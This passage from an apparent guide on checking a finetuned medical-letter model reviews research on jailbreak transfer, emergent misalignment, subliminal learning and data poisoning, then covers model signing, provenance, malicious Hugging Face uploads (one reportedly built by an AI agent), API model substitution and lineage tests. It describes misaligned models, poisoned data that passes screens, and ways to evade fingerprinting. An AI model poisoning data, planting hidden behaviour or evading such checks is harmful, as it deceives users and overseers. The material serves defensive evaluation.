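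For each pair of models, Chang and colleagues measured the correlation between the two models' failure rates across prompts. The correlation was 0.984 when the models shared a pretraining run and differed only in the seed of their safety training, 0.811 when the pretraining seed also differed, and 0.779 when the pretraining data differed too. The most effective of 91 jailbreak templates on one model was also the most effective on the other in 67% of pairs that shared a pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs that did not.

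Adding the seed to the card would not make the model's behaviour predictable. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the models twice more from its original seed, on their own hardware. The copies were only slightly more similar to the original, and to each other, than models trained from different seeds were.

The hospital group can reasonably try jailbreaks that work on the base model against the adapter, because the clinic-letter company started from the same finished base model as everyone else who uses it. How often they will work is less predictable. The seed of the safety training accounted for 19% of the variation between models in jailbreak success rates. Chang and colleagues changed only the order of the safety examples, whereas the company trained on entirely new text, so its adapter may resemble the base less than their closest pairs resembled each other.

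### Narrow training, broad effects

Besides making a model stop refusing, finetuning can introduce bad behaviour that has no obvious connection with the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues finetuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user that it was insecure. In conversations unrelated to programming, the model then said that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. They called this emergent misalignment, where a misaligned model is one that acts against what its developers and users want.

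Owain Evans, who worked on the study, described its controls in a talk also titled *Emergent Misalignment*. A model trained on secure code showed no misalignment, and a model trained on insecure code showed practically none when the training prompts asked for such code and gave a reason for wanting it. A card that listed "coding examples" would have been accurate for both of these models and for the misaligned one. The misaligned model mostly refused harmful requests, so it could have passed a test that measured only refusals.

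Later work reproduced the effect with other data and much smaller models. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports small models that gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, compared with 6% in earlier attempts. One of these models had half a billion parameters. A single adapter of rank 1, the lowest possible rank, was also enough to produce the effect. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%.

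But most finetunes probably do not have this problem. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models and describes small models as largely immune. This seems to conflict with the half-billion-parameter example, perhaps because *Model Organisms* used datasets built to produce the effect. That would show that the effect can happen in a small model, but not that it often does. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect sensitive to superficial details such as the length of the training answers. A few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, largely because of a difference in length. When the lengths were evened out, the models could go back and forth between good and bad behaviour.

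*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that researchers still disagree about why narrow data generalises so widely, and that finetunes can be misaligned in qualitatively different ways. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used the model's internal activations from before the narrow finetuning to partly predict which questions would draw misaligned answers. However, this method requires running the model, and a card contains no comparable information.

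A clean test result can also depend on the wording of the test. The newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) describes several remedies that suppress emergent misalignment on the standard questions, but the bad behaviour returns when a prompt resembles the original training context. For the clinic-letter model, such prompts would look like consultation notes, which a general safety test is unlikely to include.

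### When the data looks innocent

If the company let the hospital group read all 20,000 letters, the group could rule out some but not all of these problems. Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model can acquire a trait from data in which no reader would find it, an effect they called subliminal learning. They gave one model, the teacher, a trait such as a fondness for owls and had it continue lists of numbers. A second model, the student, sometimes showed the same fondness after training on those numbers alone. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

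According to Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, Cloud and colleagues found that the effect requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights. That may be why Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026), in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, saw no transfer in a more realistic case. They finetuned OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on financial reasoning written by the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Flash. The teacher scored 45 points higher on a 100-point censorship scale for politically sensitive questions about China than for matching questions about other countries, but the student showed no such gap. Yu and colleagues had an interest in this result because they work for CTGT, the company that released the student, but they published their prompts and scores.

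If another language model wrote half of the clinic-letter company's examples, it therefore matters which one. A model from an unrelated family seems less likely to pass on hidden traits than another finetune of the same base. The LoRA paper's title suggests the whole effect comes from training with adapters. That would reassure people who finetune all the weights, but not the hospital group, which is considering an adapter.

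Someone could also plant bad behaviour on purpose. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that small amounts of poisoned data can be enough to affect a model, and Clarke and colleagues found that adding clean data can strengthen the effect of poisoned data rather than dilute it. Inspecting each part of a dataset separately may therefore miss what the parts do together. Even an honest company that screened all its training data could not promise, from that screening alone, that the model has no hidden behaviour.

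### Training choices that reduce the drift

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that models usually master their task before they become misaligned. In most cases, finetuners could avoid the misalignment by stopping training early and still keep more than 90% of the task performance. Where early stopping was impossible, a lower learning rate removed about three quarters of the misalignment.

Other methods select the data or constrain the training. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) chooses training examples that are less likely to disturb other behaviour. In a medical setting, models trained this way were somewhat less accurate on exam questions but lost less on tests of truthfulness and bias. Peng and colleagues constrain both weights and activations during training, and report fewer harmful answers than with competing methods on four models, with little loss of accuracy.

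A finished model can also be repaired. Seth and colleagues blended some of their clinical assistant's layers with those of a safer model, which took a few seconds and raised its refusal rate on HarmBench from 57.5% to 72.0% without reducing its medical score. The rate was still well below the original 87.0%.

If the clinic-letter card describes precautions like these, the hospital group has some reason to expect less drift. But their effect varies with the model and the data, so the company would still have to measure it. After a repair, the company would have to measure it on the repaired file.

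### What the base model's safety report is worth

Suppose the clinic-letter card quotes the base developer's report that the base model refuses 80% of harmful requests. The figure may be correct, but it is a behaviour claim about a different model. In the measurements by Seth and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B refused at almost exactly this rate before finetuning, and its five finetunes refused between 40% and 78%. Other researchers' results suggest that some finetunes would refuse more than their base. The range of possible refusal rates for the finetune is therefore too wide for the hospital group to base a decision on the base model's figure.

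The report is still useful for planning tests because it shows which kinds of request the developer tried, and any weaknesses it lists are good places to start testing the finetune. The hospital group could ask the company to run the same prompts, with the same settings, on the base model with and without the finished adapter, and to publish both sets of results. The group should also ask for tests on the actual job, such as consultation notes that could lead the model to invent a medicine, because a general safety report is unlikely to cover them. If the company later retrains the adapter, even on the same letters with the same settings, it will have to run all of these tests again.

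## Establishing which model you have

Before testing the clinic-letter model, the hospital group has to know that the model's files are the ones the card describes and that doctors will use the same files. This is the easiest check on a card if the group has the files. It is much harder if somebody else runs the model and returns only the answers.

### Everything that needs a hash

A model's behaviour depends on more than its weights. Several small files control how the software combines the clinic-letter adapter with its 16-gigabyte base. Changing one of these files can change the letters the model writes, even if every weight stays the same.

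| Component | What it controls | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights | Most of what the model knows and can do | Another release with the same matrix shapes |
| Adapter weights | The changes made by finetuning | An earlier attempt, uploaded by mistake |
| Configuration | How the layers fit together, and the adapter's scaling factor *s* | Doubling *s* doubles the adapter's contribution |
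| Tokenizer | How text becomes the numbers the model receives | A different vocabulary turns the same words into different numbers |
| Chat template | The markers and fixed text around each prompt | An extra instruction that the user never sees |
| Loading code | How the software builds the model from its files | Code that does something else on the recipient's computer |
| Quantization | How many bits the software uses for each weight | Rounding that the publisher never tested |

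A hash check can miss quantization. If the hospital group's software rounds the weights to 4 bits as it loads them, every file still matches its hash, but the running model is not the one the company tested. The card therefore has to state the precision used in the tests, and the group has to record the precision it runs the model at.

The chat template is only a few lines of text, but attackers have already used it. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads between them, though downloads are not the same as victims. The main campaign used GGUF files, which hold the weights and the template together. The attacker first uploaded files with hidden malware, then later changed the template so that the model would help activate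 the malware. Someone who had kept the hash of the first version would have noticed the change. But the first version already contained the malware, so a matching hash would not have shown that the file was safe.

Some models also come with their own Python code, which the recipient's software runs if the recipient allows it. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) calls this a critical security concern. An ordinary adapter for a common base model shouldn't need such code, so if the clinic-letter download contained any, the hospital group should ask why.

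A publisher can change the files behind a model's name, so the name alone does not identify the base. Hugging Face gives each version of a repository a commit hash, which a recipient can use to request that exact version. The clinic-letter card should therefore give the base's commit hash as well as its name.

### Signing the list

The company could list all these hashes on the card, but anyone able to replace the files on the hub could probably replace the card too. A signature prevents this unless the attacker has the signing key.

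The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) maintains a format for such signatures called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* describes how it works. The publisher's software hashes every file and lists the file names and hashes in a manifest. It can add details such as a version number or training settings. It then signs the manifest and any added details and saves them in a separate file, leaving the model unchanged. The recipient's software hashes the files again, compares the hashes with those in the manifest and checks the signature. If any listed file has changed, verification fails.

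If the clinic-letter company signs only the folder with the adapter, the signature doesn't cover the base model, which is in someone else's repository. The company could cover the base model by adding its hashes to the signed details, or by signing a folder that contains both.

Hashing a model is quick. Tinfoil (2026), a company that serves models from secured hardware, reports that it packages and hashes a 183-gigabyte model in about four minutes. At that rate, the clinic-letter base model would take about 20 seconds.

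OMS accepts several kinds of key, so a company can sign with a certificate from its existing security system or with a key pair it generates itself. If the company generates its own key pair, a recipient can confirm only that the same key signed two releases, unless they have some other way of knowing who holds it.

Sigstore, a free signing service, replaces the long-lived key with a login:

1. The signer logs in with an existing account, such as a company email address.
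2. Sigstore issues a certificate, valid for a few minutes, that ties a newly made key to that account.
3. The signer's software signs the manifest and throws the key away.
4. Sigstore enters the signature and certificate in a public log that is designed so that nobody can quietly alter old entries.
5. The recipient checks the signature, the certificate and the log entry, and compares the account name with the one it expected.

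The log entry shows that the signing happened while the certificate was valid. It also lets the company look for signatures someone else has made in its name. Mihai Maruseac, who leads OpenSSF's working group on AI, said on OpenSSF's podcast in July 2026 that the group recommends Sigstore because publishers no longer have to look after keys or deal with leaked ones.

The comparison in the last step is easy to skip, but the other steps establish little without it, because anyone with an email account can produce a valid Sigstore signature. The hospital group should get the expected account name from its contract with the company, since an impostor could put any name on the card.

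### What a provenance statement adds

A signed manifest identifies the exact files but need not include their history. Software developers record that history in provenance statements, often in the in-toto format. An in-toto statement has a subject, which identifies a file by its hash, and a predicate, which is a claim about that file. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) defines one such predicate. According to *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026), this predicate identifies the source repository, the exact version of the code and the automated workflow that built the file.

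Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose similar statements for training. Each would list the datasets, training scripts, software versions, hyperparameters, hardware and log of a run, and tie them to the hash of the finished model. Before an organisation used the model, an automatic gate would check this evidence and then allow, quarantine or block the model. So far this is a design with a plan for testing it.

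The value of such a statement depends on who fills it in. If the clinic-letter company's own script does, the statement is machine-readable, but the hospital group still has only the company's word. A statement from an outside service that ran the job is better evidence. For example, the JavaScript registry npm accepts provenance only from builds on cloud-hosted machines. A company that finetunes on its own server has no outside service to provide such a statement.

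A malicious file can have a valid provenance record. In December 2024, attackers compromised Ultralytics, a widely used computer vision package. Nesbitt recounts that their first malicious releases came from the project's real release workflow and had valid provenance statements. The attackers uploaded a later batch with a stolen access token, and those releases had no provenance statements. This difference helped investigators tell the two batches apart, but a user who checked the statements would have found no warning about the first batch.

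A bill of materials can hold some of the same facts. The main formats, OWASP's CycloneDX and the Linux Foundation's SPDX, now have fields for models and datasets. Tan and colleagues propose using CycloneDX to record claims about the release, such as its file formats, any embedded code and the results of malware scans, and bundling the bill of materials with the scan reports and signatures. Without that evidence, a bill of materials only records claims, as a model card does, though in a stricter format.

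| Evidence | What it establishes if it checks out | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hash on the card | The file is the one that someone hashed for the card | An attacker replaced both the file and the card |
| Signature from a known key | Someone with the key vouched for these files | The card is false, the training data is poisoned, or the key is stolen |
| Sigstore signature | Someone logged in to the named account vouched for these files at about the logged time | The card or data is bad, or someone hijacked the account |
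| Publisher's provenance statement | The publisher claims this history for these files | The history is false |
| Build service's provenance statement | The service ran the named workflow and got these files | The workflow or its inputs are malicious |

### When someone modifies a signed model

Quantizing a model, merging it with another or finetuning all its weights produces new files with new hashes, so the parent model's signature is not valid for them. Whoever made the new model has to sign it, and that signature does not verify anything about the parent.

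An adapter is an exception because it leaves the base files unchanged. The hospital group can check the base against its developer's hashes and the adapter against the company's signature. If the company merged the adapter into the base before release, the group would have to trust the company's account of both. This is a good reason to ask for the adapter separately.

The publisher of a finetuned model can include the parent model's hash in the signed statement for that model. A recipient could then look up the parent's own signed statement and repeat the process back to the original base model, as long as every model in between has a signed statement.

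The stated link to a parent model is still a claim, but some links are easy to test. A recipient who has the parent can usually repeat a simple quantization or merge with the same software version and compare the hashes. To test a finetune this way, someone would have to repeat the training.

OMS can't yet hold such a chain in one file, because each file carries a single statement. A model with a long history would need tens of files, according to Maruseac. The next major version is supposed to combine all the statements, including statements that one model is a quantized copy of another or that a model got a certain score on a certain dataset. In July the group hadn't settled on a format. One proposal puts each signed statement on its own line, but then someone could delete an inconvenient line.

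### Who signs models now

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its catalogue, including a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. Recipients check that copy with NVIDIA's certificate, so the signature shows that NVIDIA vouched for it, but not that Meta did.

Maruseac also named Kaggle, a site for data scientists, as an early adopter. Its upload software signs the model and its servers check the signature. But Maruseac still listed adoption by hubs and by the software that loads models as work for volunteers. For now, someone has to run the check deliberately. If programs such as PyTorch checked signatures before loading a model, recipients who never think about signatures would benefit too.

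The signature is a separate file, so the clinic-letter company can upload it beside the model without waiting for its hub to act. The hospital group can then verify the signature with free software.

### A finetune that was malware

On 24 November 2026 a new Hugging Face account published "llama-3.2-1b-tuned". The name suggested an ordinary finetune of a small Llama model, but the security company JFrog found that the files were built to steal passwords and keys (summarised in ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys*, 2026). JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built and uploaded the files, but could not identify the person directing it. About five hours after the first upload, the account changed its name and published a second fake, "mistral-7b-utterance". Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day,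 and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

File scanning could catch only part of this. The first fake included files in pickle, an older format that can run code when opened, and scanners look for dangerous pickle files. The harmful part of the second fake was in its loading code. It had no weight files, so a pickle scanner had nothing to examine, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Many publishers now use safetensors, a format that stores only numbers, but it doesn't protect users from harmful code that comes with the weights.

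A recipient who insisted on a signature from a publisher they already knew would have rejected both fakes. Checking for the weights would also have exposed them, since a real model with a billion parameters takes up about 2 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Hashes alone would not have helped, because every file was exactly what the attacker had uploaded. The attacker could even have signed the files with Sigstore. The account name was also weak evidence of identity, since it changed within hours.

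File scanning would also miss the 200 altered letters in the earlier example, because it looks for harmful code and the adapter would contain only numbers.

### When the recipient never sees the files

The clinic-letter company might prefer to run the model itself and let the hospital group use it through an API, an interface for sending prompts and receiving answers over the internet. The group would then have no model files to hash, and the company could switch to a cheaper base model or a retrained adapter without telling anyone.

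*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test for such changes. The tester sends the same prompts several times each to the API and to a trusted copy of the model. Answers vary even when the models are identical, so the tester checks whether answers from the two sources differ more than answers from the same source.

To compare two answers to the same prompt, Gao and colleagues count the positions at which both have the same token. If *K*(*a*, *b*) is the average count for answers from sources *a* and *b*, the test computes

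*D* = *K*(trusted, trusted) + *K*(API, API) − 2*K*(trusted, API).

Suppose two answers from the trusted copy match at 12 of 50 positions on average, and so do two answers from the API, but an answer from the copy and one from the API match at only 9. Then *D* = 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If both sources served the same model, *D* would be close to zero. To set a threshold, the tester repeatedly draws both sets of answers from the trusted copy and records how large *D* gets by chance. The API fails if its *D* is higher than 95% of these values, which gives a false-alarm rate of 5%.

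With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting that someone had quantized the model or added a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in its text. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights. It also had a more than 50% chance of detecting finetuning on 1,000 examples after one epoch, even when the training data was computer code and the prompts came from Wikipedia. The test might therefore detect that a clinic-letter adapter had been retrained without notice, even with unrelated prompts.

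In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a company serves a particular model) that offered Llama models. The test flagged 11 as differing from the weights Meta had released. A test with a 5% false positive rate would flag one or two of 31 endpoints by chance even if they all served Meta's weights, so most of the 11 probably did differ. The test doesn't show why. A provider may have quantized the model to save money, or made a mistake in its software.

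*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identifies 17 "shadow APIs", which resell access to models such as GPT-5 without documenting where the answers come from, and 187 academic papers that used them. It audits three of these services, each offering eight models, for a total of 24 endpoints.

The main test used LLMmap, which sends an endpoint a set of chosen questions and finds the closest match to its answers in a database of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints matched a different model from the one advertised, and three more matched the advertised model but were unusually far from it. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 most closely matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

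Zhang and colleagues measured the error rates on six endpoints they set up themselves, three that served the claimed model and three that substituted another. LLMmap wrongly flagged honest endpoints 3% of the time and missed substitutions 5% of the time. Model Equality Testing gave false alarms 4.67% of the time and missed 18.67% of substitutions, which fits the power that Gao and colleagues had reported.

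I'd expect fewer errors on this small testbed than in the real market, where there are many more ways to swap a model.

 

In the audit, one endpoint sold as GPT-5-mini matched GPT-5, a more expensive model that no seller would substitute to save money. Two sold as Gemini-2.0-flash matched the newer Gemini-2.5-flash. LLMmap may be confusing closely related models in such cases, so the audit's figure of 11 is probably an upper estimate of substitutions rather than a count of frauds.

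A service can pass a fingerprint check and still perform much worse than the official API. All three services passed the check for Gemini-2.5-flash, but their accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, was about 37%, compared with 83.82% through Google's own API. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services ran the real model with its reasoning switched off or cut short, which would matter to a hospital as much as getting a different model.

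A provider can also divert only some requests to another model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* and other recent work treour this as a separate problem, because a few substituted answers are hard to detect among many genuine ones. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual answers that would be very unlikely from the advertised model. With 200 requests, costing less than $0.16, it had a false-alarm rate of at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest endpoints. When a tenth of the answers came from another model, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings.

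*KBF* (2026), which uses the limits of a model's knowledge as its fingerprint, reports better figures. Its test caught all 155 substitutions and raised no alarm on 16 honest controls. But 16 controls are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a test that wrongly flags one honest provider in six would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 16.

Quantization remains hard to determine from a model's answers alone. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) often distinguished two endpoints that declared different precision for the same model, but different companies ran them, so something else in their set-ups could explain the difference.

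All these tests need a trusted source of answers for comparison. If the clinic-letter company never releases its adapter, the hospital group can only compare the API's current answers with earlier ones. This could reveal a later change, but not whether the company served the right model in the first place. The group would also have to keep testing, since the company could change the model the day after a test.

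### Tying a server to a hash

A provider can instead prove which files its server loads. Tinfoil does this with a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated region that can sign a report of the code it started with. But the server loads the weights after it has started, so that report doesn't cover them.

Tinfoil gets around this by putting a hash of the weights into the server's start-up settings, which the report does cover. It divides the model files into 4-kilobyte blocks, hashes each block, then hashes groups of those hashes together until one 32-byte root hash remains. Whenever the server reads a block from disk, the operating system checks it against the root hash and blocks the read if they don't match. The user's software checks the signed report and compares the root hash in it with the expected one.

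A file signature doesn't protect against an operator who verifies a signed model and then alters the files before the server loads them. Tinfoil's server guards against this by checking every block as it reads it. By the company's own measurements, the checks require about 0.8% more storage and make loading take about 80% longer, but they don't slow answers once the model is in memory. The user still has to trust the hardware's manufacturer and the code that does the checking.

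For a public model, anyone can download the same files and calculate the root hash. The clinic-letter company could keep its adapter private and publish only the hash, but the hospital group would then have no files to check it against. The group could still test the model through the API, write the root hash into the contract, and have its software refuse to send a patient's notes to a server that reports a different hash.

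## Testing whether the model descends from the declared base

A valid signature on the clinic-letter model doesn't show which base it came from. If the company releases the adapter already merged into the base, or a finetune of all the weights, the hospital group has to test whether the model came from the declared base. It should also ask whether the model has an ancestor not listed on the card.

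An undeclared parent may have a licence that forbids the group's use, or flaws that the finetune inherited. Cisco, which sells security products, points out that if someone finds a vulnerability in a base model, organisations can't tell which of their other models have it unless they know the ancestry. Some buyers have rules about where a model comes from. Splunk's *Mitigating AI Supply Chain Risk Through Model Origin Visibility* describes a draft US government contract clause from March 2026 that would ban AI components from outside the country. The US defence act for fiscal year 2026 bans DeepSeek's models from intelligence systems.

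Publishers sometimes leave out the base model. In 2024, two of the students behind Llama3-V apologised and withdrew it after outsiders showed that it closely matched MiniCPM-V, a Chinese team's model. In 2025, Yoon and colleagues compared model weights and argued that Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied this.

### Subtracting the declared base

If the adapter has been merged, the hospital group can test the declared base by subtracting its weights from those of the released model. In each matrix the adapter changed, the difference should be *sBA*, which has a rank of at most 16, apart from rounding errors. The unchanged parts, such as the token embeddings, should match exactly if the company kept the same precision. A different base, even one with matrices of the same shape, would leave differences throughout the model.

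This doesn't work for a finetune of all the weights, because the difference may not have a low rank. It also doesn't work through an API, where the group has no weights to subtract. In those cases, the group has to judge whether the two models resemble each other more than unrelated models would.

### Comparing the next word

Finetuning usually preserves much of a model's behavior. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) use this to test, with only API access, whether a suspect model descends from a candidate parent. They compare the suspect with the candidate and with several control models, which are similar to the candidate but are not ancestors of the suspect.

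1. The tester collects unfinished sentences of 5 to 20 words, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile". Sentences with an obvious next word are no use, because most models would continue them in the same way.
2. Every model gives its most likely next token for each sentence.
3. The tester calculates the agreement μ, the share of sentences on which the suspect and the candidate give the same token. For each control *i*, the tester calculates the same share, μᵢ, between that control and the suspect.
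4. A z-test for each control gives a p-value, the probability of a lead at least this large if the candidate were really no closer to the suspect than the control.
5. The tester corrects for having made several comparisons and accepts the candidate as a parent only if it beats every control.

The correction is the Holm-Bonferroni method. With *m* controls, the smallest p-value must be no more than 0.05/*m*, the next no more than 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. The correction matters most when several controls are close to the candidate.

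Suppose the hospital group tries 1,000 sentences on the clinic-letter model, and the model agrees with its declared base on 520 of them. The group uses three controls, including an older release from the same family as the base. The z-score is

*z* = (μ − μᵢ) / √(2*q*(1 − *q*)/1,000),

where *q* is the average of μ and μᵢ. These invented counts give the following results:

| Control | Agreements out of 1,000 | *z* | p-value | Largest p-value allowed |
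|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated model A | 330 | 8.59 | below 0.0001 | 0.0167 |
| Unrelated model B | 350 | 7.67 | below 0.0001 | 0.025 |
| Older release from the same family | 470 | 2.24 | 0.013 | 0.05 |

The declared base passes all three comparisons. If the older release had agreed on 490 sentences, the p-value for that comparison would have been 0.09 and the base would have failed. With 3,000 sentences and the same rates of agreement, the p-value would fall to 0.01 and the base would pass.

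To look for an undeclared base, the group can test many candidates at once. The test picks the model with the highest agreement. If that model is a control, the test returns no parent. Otherwise, it checks that the model beats all the others.

Nikolić and colleagues tried this search on two collections of Hugging Face models, one with 100 declared finetunes of 10 base models and the other with 383 derived models and 57 possible parents. With 3,000 prompts, 90–95% of the parents the search identified were correct (its precision), and it found 80–90% of the true relationships (its recall). Precision was close to 100% when the tester started with a particular suspected parent. But the wrong parents in that trial were chosen at random, and a mistaken card is more likely to list a close relative of the real base.

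In the second collection, going from 500 to 2,000 prompts raised recall from 56% to 77% but lowered precision from 95% to 92%, because the test began to detect similarities unrelated to descent. The choice of controls matters more than the number of prompts. With only four controls picked at random, precision fell to 55% in the first collection and below 10% in the second. Two medical models can agree because they cover the same subject, so the hospital group should include some medical models among its controls.

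### When there may be several ancestors

This test can identify only one parent. If a publisher merges two models and the result agrees equally with both, the test returns no parent. A chain of finetunes can cause the same problem, because the grandparent may resemble the model almost as closely as the parent does.

*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that returns a set of likely ancestors. It measures each candidate's average distance from the suspect and finds the one that stands out most for being close. It then shuffles each prompt's scores among the candidates 1,000 times. If at most 5% of the shuffles produce a candidate that stands out as much, the method moves the original candidate from the pool to the set and repeats the process with the rest until none stands out.

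The benchmark contained 455 models with up to 3 billion parameters. When two of 50 candidates were true ancestors, the set included both 96% of the time and averaged 2.1 members. Qiu and colleagues used 100,000 prompts, though results levelled off between 15,000 and 70,000. That many prompts is manageable on the group's own computers but could be expensive or slow through an API.

The method guarantees that, given enough prompts, the set will contain every true ancestor in the pool with at least 95% probability. It doesn't limit how often the set includes unrelated models, so a model's presence in the set doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that it is an ancestor. The method also can't find a parent that isn't in the pool. And because the method measures only resemblance, it is hard to see how the guarantee could hold if heavy retraining has erased the finetuned model's resemblance to an ancestor.

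### Comparing decisions instead of wording

A model's next word also depends on the chat template around the prompt. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) measured this effect in *Stemma* using AUC, the probability that a test scores a related pair of models above an unrelated pair. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The next-word test had an AUC of 0.988 when every model received plain text, but 0.556 when each model received prompts in its usual format. The hospital group should therefore send the same plain text to every model, though an API may not allow it.

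Stemma uses multiple-choice questions to compare the models' answers rather than their phrasing. It starts from 3,000 public exam questions and keeps 40 that the candidate parent answers wrongly. Correct answers reveal little about ancestry because good models share them. For each question kept, the parent must give the same wrong answer by a wide margin, whatever the order of the options, and an unrelated model must rarely give it. The name comes from the study of manuscripts, in which scholars trace one copy to another through shared variants.

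In one comparison, a chat version of Qwen2.5-7B matched its parent's answers on 39 of the 40 selected questions, while an unrelated Qwen3 model matched them on 10. On 40 questions chosen at random, the figures were 32 and 21. Across 770 pairs of models, Stemma detected 87.8% of the related pairs at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the unrelated ones. Choosing the questions for a parent takes about 4.5 minutes, and testing a suspect takes 38 seconds.

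However, Stemma counts all members of a family as related, including two finetunes of the same base. It could show that the clinic-letter model belongs to the declared family, but not whether the company started from the plain version or the chat version.

Another test, LLMPrint, searches for prompts on which a base model gives one randomly chosen token only a slightly higher probability than another, then checks whether the suspect model ranks those tokens the same way. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports high detection rates and almost no false alarms on about 700 finetuned or quantized models. But when Zhang and colleagues ran LLMPrint on their own benchmark, its AUC was 0.516, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. Prompt format can't fully explain this, because the AUC was still only 0.615 when the parents were chat models and received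 their prompts in chat format. A recipient should therefore try any lineage test on models of known ancestry before relying on its published error rates.

### Comparing the weights

With the weights in hand, the prompt format no longer matters. Cisco's Model Provenance Kit, which Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) covered at its release in April, is a free program that runs on an ordinary processor. It compares five features of two models:

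- how the numbers that represent different tokens relate to one another
- how large those numbers are
- the small normalization layers, which change little in finetuning
- how the overall size of the weights varies from layer to layer
- the weights themselves, in a sample of matching layers

For the last of these, the kit calculates the cosine between two lists of weights, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and about 0 if the models were trained independently. It combines the five results into a score from 0 to 1 and treats 0.70 or more as a sign of common origin. It can also search a database of about 150 base models for the closest matches, which helps when the recipient has no particular undeclared parent in mind.

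Cisco reports 4 errors on 111 pairs, 55 of them related and 56 unrelated. All four involved extreme changes, such as distilling a 12-layer model into a much narrower one with 4 layers, or rebuilding a model's vocabulary, so they were probably all related pairs that the test missed. If so, the test raised no false alarms on the 56 unrelated pairs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be about 5%.

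The kit first compares the two models' configurations and can declare them related on that basis, without loading the weights. This is questionable because Cisco itself says that many independent models have identical architectures and that a configuration file can't show whether someone copied the weights. The hospital group should therefore check that any match it relies on came from comparing the weights.

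Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, try to separate a parent from a more distant ancestor. Their method builds an extra model from the weights of the parent (θ_P) and the child (θ_C) and the weights from which the parent's own training began (θ₀):

θ_Δ = θ₀ + θ_P − θ_C.

This extra model is meant to capture what the child lost or changed during finetuning. The method runs the same test inputs through the parent, the child and the extra model, and turns their responses into vectors. A small trained network then combines the child's vector with the extra model's. If the declared parent is the real one, the combination should be close to the parent's vector.

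In families of image classifiers, similarity scores clustered around 0.83–0.88 for parents, 0.54–0.57 for grandparents and 0.39–0.45 for great-grandparents, while unrelated models mostly scored below 0.20. These differences could expose a publisher who named a grandparent as the parent. Shang and colleagues also apply the method to language models, but the method needs θ₀, which the base model's developer may not have published.

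A publisher can deliberately make weights harder to compare. For example, reordering the units inside a layer, along with the weights that connect to them, leaves the model's answers unchanged but lowers the cosine similarity between matching lists of weights. The black-box tests of Nikolić and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues have a similar weakness, because both assume that the publisher has not altered the model specifically to evade the test.

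### Merging, quantization and heavy retraining

The tests also differ in how well they cope with ordinary changes to a model.

| Test | Merging | Quantization | Heavy retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word test (Nikolić and colleagues) | Can return no parent if two are equally close | Should work if most next words stay the same | Misses parents as agreement falls |
| Ancestor set (Qiu and colleagues) | Can return several parents, though the benchmark tested chains of derivation | Counts as descent | Signal weakens with each generation |
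| Stemma (Zhang and colleagues) | Included in the benchmark | Included in the benchmark | Benchmark includes specialised and distilled models |
| LLMPrint (Hu and colleagues) | Outside its stated definition of descent | Tested on 230 quantized models | Misses tend to be models whose general ability has dropped sharply |
| Provenance Kit (Cisco) | Benchmark includes merged adapters | Detected every quantized relative | Can fail after a rebuilt vocabulary or extreme distillation |
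| Lineage attestation (Shang and colleagues) | Considered as a way to evade detection | Needs the weights converted back to ordinary numbers | Score falls with each generation |

The clinic-letter model should be an easy case for most of these tests, since 1,875 steps of adapter training change a model far less than continued pretraining does. If a test shows no resemblance to the declared base, the hospital group has good reason to ask the company for an explanation.

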